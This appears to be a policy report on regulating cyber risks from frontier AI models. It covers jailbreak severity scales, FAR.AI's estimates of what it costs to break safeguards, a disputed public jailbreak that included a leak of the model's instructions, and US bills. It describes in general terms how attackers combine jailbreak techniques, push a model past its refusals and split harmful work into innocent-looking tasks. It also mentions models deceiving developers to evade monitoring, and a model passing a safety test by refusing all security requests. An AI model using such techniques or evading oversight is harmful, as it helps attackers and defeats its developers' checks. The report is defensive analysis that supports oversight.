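Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block a dangerous model. In its 12 June statement, it called for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days before the order. Rozenshtein quotes his view that the government should be able to stop a frontier model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the controls ended, Anthropic added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

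The June order met almost none of these conditions. The Commerce Department adapted a law written for other purposes, gave the company no written reasons, published no outside assessment and singled out one developer.

Anthropic would benefit from its own conditions, since a careful process gives a developer time to argue while it keeps selling its model. A third-party assessment could take weeks, and a dangerous jailbreak can spread within days. But a statute could allow a short emergency order and still require the government to disclose its evidence to the developer immediately and submit the order to independent review soon afterwards. The European Commission's interim powers are a partial precedent.

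A statute should also allow milder measures than a complete shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States uses blunt tools because it has neither a standard process for evaluating frontier models nor proportionate remedies. In June, a regulator able to impose narrower restrictions could have ordered Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Defenders would still have lost Fable 5's help for a couple of weeks, but everyone else could have kept using it for other work.

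## Scales for rating how severe a jailbreak is

In June 2026, Anthropic and the White House agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered. Establishing that the model was jailbroken could not settle the disagreement, because the term covers both a model that repeats an attack from a beginners' tutorial and one that writes working code for breaking into a hospital's network. A regulator has to tell these cases apart before deciding whether to demand a report, a fix or a withdrawal.

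Existing rules mostly leave developers to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Under the EU's code, a provider must update its report if a jailbreak seriously undermines its case for releasing the model, and Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about "significant" jailbreaks. With an agreed scale, a law could require developers to report the most severe jailbreaks within a day and the rest within a month.

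### How software security does it

Security teams rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005 and gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if it does more damage, or if an attacker can use it over the internet, without a password, or without tricking anyone. Flaws that score 9 or above count as critical. Officials have based rules on these scores. In 2019, for example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix flaws rated one level below critical.

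Jailbreaks are harder to score than software flaws. Anyone with a copy of a program can usually check a reported flaw, which stays the same until the maker issues a patch. A model may answer the same prompt differently on each try, and its developer can change its safety classifiers overnight. The harm also depends on what the model can do once someone has jailbroken it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

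Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, soon after Fable 5 came back online. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS and drafted with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

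- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
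- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since the first axis already covers hacking expertise.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

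The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything.

People can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced a single output dangerous enough to justify a higher level, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a weakness that will take a long time to fix. Or it may be much worse when combined with other unresolved jailbreaks.

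In Anthropic's worked examples, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, and a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, the highest.

The draft handles one difficult case quite well. The hackers in the 2025 Claude campaign used mostly free tools and relied on Claude for labour and speed. The draft counts speeding up experts as a gain, so their jailbreak would probably score well above zero, although Claude's false reports of working passwords would lower the score.

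The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from arguing down an unwelcome total, but a developer who wants a low level can still score capability gain at zero. Scoring then stops, and it is unclear whether anyone could raise the level afterward.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free, widely used logging component. The flaw let attackers take over servers remotely and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find it.

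In the 2021 version, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something very valuable and scores as severe. In the present-day version, every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak scores CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in both versions.

Log4Shell's CVSS score, by contrast, has stayed at the maximum of 10 since 2021. This is reasonable too, because an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. CVSS measures how dangerous the flaw is, but a regulator deciding whether to act against a model mostly needs to know how much the jailbreak helped someone find the flaw, which CJS measures.

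### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic called the Amazon jailbreak minor before it published the draft. The scores below are inferences from public accounts of the finding, and neither company has endorsed them.

| Axis | What is publicly known | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested reproduced the one exploit | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
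| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but the public does not know how varied they were | Above zero, probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fable 5 wrote one exploit itself, but the effort this took is not public | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | Amazon found the technique within days of the release and has not published it | Zero if confidentiality decides it, higher if other people could easily find it |

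If the first score is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. The draft therefore supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak did not justify taking the model offline.

But if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, capability gain could be as high as 4. A scorer should therefore try a new jailbreak on the hardest tasks the model can do before giving it a zero. The draft would be much better if it required this.

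The discoverability score is also debatable. Amazon has not published the technique, which supports a score of zero, but its researchers found it so quickly that others might too, which supports a higher score. The scorer would have to judge how much effort other people would need to find it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the testing non-profit FAR.AI, estimates that kind of effort in dollars.

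A jailbreak can also score zero even though the safeguards failed. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. They should always block exploit writing, but they should block the search for flaws only if other widely available models could not easily find them. By that standard, the exploit in Amazon's report was a failure of the safeguards, even though it may have given attackers nothing new. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to fix such a failure without restricting the model.

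### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system.

The Forum's proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes. The Forum may have merged Anthropic's discoverability axis into another or dropped it. The more important change is that the proposal comes from an industry body instead of one company. This should make it easier for developers to compare jailbreaks of different models, although it does not show that every member has agreed to use the scale. Three of the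 Forum's members had also worked on Anthropic's draft, so the proposal is not independent confirmation that the approach is sound.

No government appears to have adopted either scale. The EU's code, California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the June executive order all predate both scales. A regulator could still use one without new legislation, for example by asking developers to include a score when they report a jailbreak.

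### When rival models catch up

A jailbreak's severity rating falls as rival models improve, because capability gain depends on what else is available. If five developers each sold a model that could break into well-defended networks, and someone jailbroke all five, each developer could point to the other four and argue that its own jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. All five jailbreaks could then score zero even though the public was in more danger than ever.

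The draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" among the tools an attacker already has. This leaves unclear whether a rival model counts if it helps attackers only after a jailbreak. If it does, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models, and developers would have less reason to strengthen their own safeguards.

In the draft's defence, fixing one model does little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and the fix may take a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic argues that once many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. A jailbreak score also doesn't have to measure the general level of danger, because developers already set thresholds for that. A February 2026 report by the Frontier Model Forum describes these thresholds as the point where a model's cyber abilities may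 call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

Scoring a jailbreak against the tools available today works for a decision about a single model, but a regulator also needs to know whether the whole market is becoming more dangerous. The regulator could ask for a second score against a fixed list, such as the tools available in January 2026. If the first score fell while the second stayed high, officials would know that the danger had spread to other models.

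*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers who find flaws in AI, sets out a scale with no moving baseline. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 by how many developers and models it affects, how easily it adapts to other subjects, and how dangerous the output is. A technique gets four of the ten points just for working on every developer's models. In the example of the five developers, the 0DIN score would be higher if one technique had broken all five models. But a jailbreak that worked on many models and produced only tutorial material could also score fairly high, a mistake that Anthropic's zero rule prevents.

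### When the developer does the scoring

A high score could mean bad publicity, an expensive fix or an order to withdraw the model, so a developer has good reason to score low. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and give no guarantee that they will act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so he has seen the process closely. (He also has an interest in companies taking outside testers seriously.)

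Developers have the best information about how severe a jailbreak is, because they can search their records for other uses of the technique and test it on versions of the model that nobody else has. A sensible compromise would let the developer give the first score and let an outside body raise or lower it. Software offers a partial precedent, since companies often score the flaws in their own products and the US government's National Vulnerability Database has for years published its own scores.

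For jailbreaks, the outside body could be CAISI or UK AISI, which both already test safeguards. CNAS wants the US government to take on this role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the security and health agencies write an official hazard scale within six months. The scale would be based on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. It would rate whole models, so officials would still need a separate scale for jailbreaks.

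The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If the body also scored jailbreaks, it could stop one company from rating its own more leniently than the others do, but all three would still share an interest in low scores.

### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

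The public often cannot check a score. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his evidence as screenshots that appeared to show useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also published what he said were the model's internal instructions.

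Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

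Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "jailbreak". In its draft a few weeks later, Anthropic accepted that some jailbreaks unlock only minor things. On that broader view, the hacker probably did jailbreak Fable 5 if the screenshots are real, because refusal training is a safeguard. If Anthropic is right about the content, the cybersecurity part would be rated CJS-0. The internal instructions would not count at all, because Anthropic publishes them itself and does not treat revealing them as a security risk. A scale is useful here because both sides could call the incident a jailbreak and argue about how severe it was.

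The scale cannot resolve disputes about what happened, however. A screenshot does not prove which model produced an answer, especially since Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and only Anthropic has the records that would show which one did. Neither the hacker nor the company is a reliable judge of the other's evidence, because the hacker gains attention from a dramatic claim and the company gains customers from a denial.

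A full public report of a serious jailbreak would teach people how to repeat it. According to *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum has expert reviewers check its cyber publications for this kind of danger before release. It would be better than full publication to give the prompts, outputs and usage records to a government tester in confidence, and then publish the four axis scores with a short explanation of each. The tester would have to act quickly, since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for only 30 days.

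## What it costs to break current safeguards, and a proposed minimum standard

A severity score measures how much a known jailbreak helps an attacker. Regulators also need to know how hard it is to find a new one. Developers have usually measured this by comparing each model with their own previous one. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a common measure, estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold.

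### How FAR.AI tested the models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researchers tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July, after Fable 5 had returned to the market with its new classifier.

The team wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical requests, which outside experts reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use. The technical cyber requests concern malware, network intrusion, stolen credentials, data theft, denial of service, and gaining extra privileges on a machine.

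FAR.AI then collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it produced specific, usable help on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests, and used the full set of 72 only for those that worked on at least half of the 24.

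Automated graders judged the answers. On a sample of 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders agreed with the human labels 89% of the time and missed about a quarter of the jailbreaks. They did better on cyber requests, where they missed 5 of 44 jailbreaks and never counted a failed attempt as a success. The cyber results are therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. However, nobody checked whether the answers were technically correct, so some of the malware might not have run.

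### Which models held

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any area. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer chose, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as getting harmful information "across every domain we tested". This description is looser than the paper, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single area and reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

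The table below shows the cyber results separately. The two cost columns use a fuller estimate than the simple average. The last column gives the share of cyber requests FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak that a filter stopped before the model began to answer.

| Model | Cost if the attacker screens combinations first | Cost if the attacker fully tests every one | Requests blocked before the model answers |
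|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $206 | $954 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | About $6,200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | 81% of technical requests, 94% of open ones |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | 100% |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly all of these 72 cyber requests when FAR.AI asked directly. FAR.AI tried each request ten times. Gemini never complied, and Grok complied with three of the 72. Their refusal training worked against direct requests, but neither model had a separate filter to stop a jailbreak that got past that training.

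Google's filter stopped at least 97% of the biological requests before Gemini answered, and SpaceXAI's stopped more than 80%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either model in biology. Both companies apparently know how to build such a filter but had not extended it to hacking. Such filters aren't the only defense, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted jailbreaks in chemistry and explosives, where OpenAI's filter blocked few requests in advance.

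Newer models are not always better protected. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten among expert-chosen combinations, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas, including cyber. A separate ranking in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, published in August 2026 by the network security company F5, also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

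### How the cost estimate works

FAR.AI's simplest cost figure is the money it spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, for a total of about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 random combinations. It found 18 for Gemini at $278 each, for a total of about $5,000, or $5 per combination. Each Gemini jailbreak cost nearly five times as much, mainly because 3.5 times as many combinations worked on Grok 4.5.

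An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten slight variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate a second figure:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

The first cost column in the table assumes an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and, if at least four succeed, tests it on another 95, for 103 in total. A sample of 103 is the smallest that can reliably distinguish a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If one combination in ten passed the first screen, the attacker would make 8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, instead of 103. This is why the costs in the first column are so much lower than those in the second.

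The simple average makes cyber the cheapest area in which to jailbreak Grok, at $24 per jailbreak, but the second method makes it the most expensive of the four areas in which jailbreaks succeeded. The second method gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely pass, and many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were probably one or the other.

The dollar figures also vary a lot with the assumptions. When only the attacker's method of screening combinations changes, Grok's median cost across the five areas ranges from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same in every variation the paper reports, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices. This matters for anyone who wants to write one of these prices into law.

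### What "more than $14,200" means

When a search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate, so FAR.AI used a statistical rule of thumb. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, 1,000 random tries would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one that does. Using this kind of reasoning, Timm and colleagues estimate a minimum cost of about $14,200.

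The paper gives the same minimum cost for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok and Gemini in biology. This minimum reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it doesn't measure the strength of any safeguard or show which of the two best models is harder to break. The real cost could be $15,000 or several million dollars, and there may be no working combination.

The cost could also be far lower for an attacker who uses another method. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Its head, Adam Gleave, said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The team also tested only conversations, not agents with tools. It chose requests with no innocent interpretation, while the hackers in the 2025 Claude campaign split their work into tasks that each looked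 legitimate, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still help with an attack of that kind.

Even at face value, $14,200 is a trivial sum for a state intelligence service. It is a more serious obstacle for a teenager or a small criminal group. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes it.

### The Minimal Standard

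Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Its only requirement is that developers use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no "known or readily discoverable" jailbreak of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection reliably gets usable help. The standard does not prescribe particular measures for achieving this.

- The jailbreaks are the 67 techniques and their combinations. Version 1.0 excludes adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI intends to consider for later versions.
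- "Reliably" means, in the tests, success on at least 75% of the requests in an area.
- Usable help means specific guidance towards the harmful goal, such as methods or working steps. A vague or general answer does not count.
- The areas are the same five, so a developer cannot make up for weak cyber safeguards with strong biological ones.

Based on the published results, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models meet the standard in all five areas, although FAR.AI could try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Google's and SpaceXAI's models meet the standard only in biology.

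Timm and colleagues recommend five defences that could help a developer reach the standard. They say leading developers already use such methods in production, but the public evidence about who uses each one is uneven.

| Recommended defence | Public evidence by developer |
|---|---|
| Monitor the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer | OpenAI researchers have published work on the method |
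| Monitor signals inside the model for signs of a harmful answer | Anthropic researchers have published a version designed for production use |
| Filter requests and answers with separate systems | Anthropic blocked harmful requests in all five areas, OpenAI mostly in biology and cyber, Google almost only in biology, and SpaceXAI mostly in biology with some in chemistry |
| Train the model to put its developer's rules above a user's instructions | OpenAI researchers have published work on the method |
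| Test combinations of jailbreaks, not just single ones | FAR.AI does this itself, but gives no list of developers that do |

A company may publish a defence without using it in its products, and outsiders can confidently observe only the filters. Enforcing a law that required all five defences would therefore take inspectors inside each company. It would be easier to enforce a requirement that products resist jailbreaks, since FAR.AI ran its tests through the same paid access as ordinary business customers.

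All of the standard's test requests are harmful, so a developer could pass by refusing every question about computer security. Anthropic's wide safety margin helps Fable 5 in a test like this. A regulator who adopted the standard should add a set of harmless security requests and require the model to answer most of them.

### How long expert testers need

UK AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested and that protection varied between companies.

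The clearest cyber result came in 2026. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these included long exchanges in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm whether the final version was effective because the version it received had a configuration problem.

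FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5, and none worked. This may be because of OpenAI's updates, or because FAR.AI used fixed attacks while the institute's experts could adapt theirs. If an expert charged $300 an hour, six hours would cost $1,800, far below the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI calculates when its own search fails. The institute's early progress against Fable 5 also suggests that experts can break a model for less than that minimum. A clean result from FAR.AI shows that a model resists cheap, known attacks, but it is weak evidence of how long the model would resist a skilled person.

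Both kinds of test are worth having. FAR.AI's test is cheap and identical for every model. Measuring how long experts take to break the safeguards gives a result closer to the time a serious attacker would spend, but it depends on who the experts are and how much the developer helps them.

### From a measurement to a legal floor

A law could require that jailbreaking a model take a minimum amount of effort, since testers can measure that effort and compare it across models. It cannot reasonably demand a model that nobody will ever jailbreak.

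Suppose a law covered every model above a certain level of hacking ability. Before a developer sold such a model to the general public, an approved tester would try 1,000 fresh combinations from a standard collection, and a team of experts would then attack the model for 40 hours. The developer could release the model if neither found a universal cyber jailbreak. The versions of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that FAR.AI tested would fail the first part, and the version of GPT-5.5 that the British institute broke would fail the second after six hours. If somebody found a jailbreak three months after release, the developer would not be in breach as long as it fixed the problem quickly.

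The first part is feasible, because two companies already pass it and the random search cost FAR.AI only a few thousand dollars per model, excluding staff time and building the tools. Forty hours of expert work is also affordable, but it is uncertain whether any current model would pass that test. A legislature might sensibly begin by requiring developers to pass the first part and only to report their result on the second.

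The law should specify a test, not a minimum dollar cost for breaking a model's safeguards. The cost estimate for one model can vary roughly eightfold depending on the attacker's assumed screening method, so a rule that required "a cost of at least $10,000" would lead to arguments about the calculation. It is much harder to dispute whether a tester found a universal jailbreak under a fixed procedure.

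Some existing rules could support such a minimum standard without new legislation. Google and xAI signed the EU code, which binds them to maintain robust safeguards but sets no numerical threshold. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask them why their models failed to resist attacks that competitors' models withstood. In California, SB 53 would require a developer that wrote the Minimal Standard into its safety framework to follow it. FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models should get scarce testing time.

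### Objections to a floor

Safeguard test results go out of date quickly. By mid-November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, had reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, neither of which was in FAR.AI's July results. Developers can also change their filters after a test, and attackers invent new techniques.

This is a good reason to keep the list of techniques out of the statute. A legislature could set the general requirement and let an agency update the test every few months, as FAR.AI plans to do with its own. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model and after any major change to the safeguards. Automated testing is fast enough for this. Gray Swan has published 78 model reports, and in the newest ones a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with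 Gemini 4 Neon. These figures count single successes, not universal jailbreaks, so they are not comparable with FAR.AI's. Expert testing is slower and would be most likely to fall behind.

Developers might also train their models to pass the test. This is partly the purpose, since a model that has learned to resist 67 common techniques in millions of combinations is harder to misuse. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix what it had found. But a developer might block the exact wording in the test and leave the underlying weakness alone. Companies tend to block well-known prompts word for word, so FAR.AI rewrote most of the techniques it took from public sources. An official tester could draw a new random sample each time and keep some techniques secret. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.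 Expert testers provide a further check because they can improvise new attacks that the developer could not have trained against.

The hardest objection to a minimum standard to answer is that attackers will move to the weakest model. FAR.AI makes this point itself, but it is as much an argument for a standard as against one. Making Fable 5 twice as hard to jailbreak does little good if a criminal can get similar help from Grok for $206. Raising the weakest commercial models to the level of the strongest would leave attackers no easier commercial model to switch to. A voluntary standard is least likely to persuade the companies that most need to improve, which favours a binding one.

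A minimum standard in American or European law would still not cover models that people can download and run without safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, these models now lag closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The standard would therefore give defenders perhaps half a year before a given level of hacking ability became available without safeguards. That is long enough to find and patch many flaws, but only if defenders can use the newest models during that time and the standard applies from the day of release. Waiting three months after release for test results would waste half of that time.

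## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

The Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Congress had given the department no power designed for dangerous AI models. Several bills, none of which has become law, would create such a power, along with duties to assess models and report incidents.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the bills. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan and four other cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released seven weeks earlier.

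### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. California's SB 53 has the same threshold. The bill's heavier duties depend on the size of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
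| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The June draft had set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The new test also covers companies that spend heavily on models before they earn much revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the bill, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance).

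A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. For hacking, the ban on lowering them is probably a mistake. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with somewhat less than 10^26 operations may soon hack as well as one trained with more, and the Under Secretary could not extend the bill to cover it.

### Which harms count

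Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of these ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
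- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or extortion, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act miss most attacks in which a person jailbreaks a model and directs it. The FRONTIER Act would cover such an attack if it did enough damage, because the bill also covers help with a cyber weapon.

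The bill does not define "cyber weapon". A program that spreads by itself and wipes hospital computers would surely qualify, but a list of stolen passwords that a model has tested and sorted might not. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude supplied mostly labour and speed, and the hackers relied on free tools. A developer could argue that Claude's help was not a weapon or that it was publicly available. The damage would also have had to exceed $1 billion, not counting any fall in the victims' share prices.

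The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than in an AI model. A jailbreak that only gets a model to repeat a published tutorial therefore creates no catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft severity scale has a similar rule, but it leaves unclear whether help from a rival's model counts as already available. The exclusion in the FRONTIER Act settles this for information, so five developers could not excuse their jailbreaks by pointing to one another. (The weapons clause is less careful. It refers only to help that is "not publicly available", and a developer might try the same excuse there.)

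### What developers must test and block

A large developer's framework must set out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, how the company tests for them, and how an outside party assesses whether the company's mitigations work. The June executive order deals only with capability.

The bill does not require any particular test or mention jailbreaks in the developers' duties. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and these could fill the gap by, for example, requiring every framework to include a search like FAR.AI's for universal jailbreaks. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow". A developer would probably argue that officials may decide which subjects a framework covers but not how strong its safeguards must be.

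Every frontier developer must publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It can redact details of its safeguards if it gives the Under Secretary a full copy. Allowing these redactions seems right, since the details might help an attacker.

The bill holds very large developers to a general standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and does not list requests that a model must refuse. A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits, and its weak cyber safeguards leave a 2% chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model passes, even if the company could have removed most of that risk with a $20 million filter.

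Weighing a model's benefits has some merit. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the medicines do enough good, and a standard that ignored benefits would push developers to refuse all security work, including defenders' requests. But weighing benefits allows more useful models to have weaker safeguards. The benefits are also very hard to estimate, and the developer's estimates will usually be the most optimistic.

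A better standard would also require assessors to check whether the developer had left out an affordable safeguard that its competitors already use. In FAR.AI's July tests, for example, Google and SpaceXAI filtered biological requests but not cyber ones. An assessor could easily find both companies' models acceptable under the bill's standard if their benefits were large, but would have trouble justifying the missing cyber filter under the stricter standard.

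### What developers must report

A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to the model's parameters without permission, alters them or steals them;
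- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bill's list of reportable incidents is wider than California's, which counts theft of parameters or loss of control only if someone is hurt. But it leaves out jailbreaks that have caused no catastrophic harm. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak that got working exploits out of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it. The same would be true if a gang used the technique to steal $50,000 from each of 200 small firms, because the $10 million total would be too small to count as catastrophic. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a regulator might apply the phrase to a jailbreak, but it more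 naturally describes a model that acts against everyone's instructions.

The July text of the bill does not require developers to report incidents, and it would also stop states from filling this gap. Its preemption clause bars them from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, including for a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which would describe a serious jailbreak quite well.

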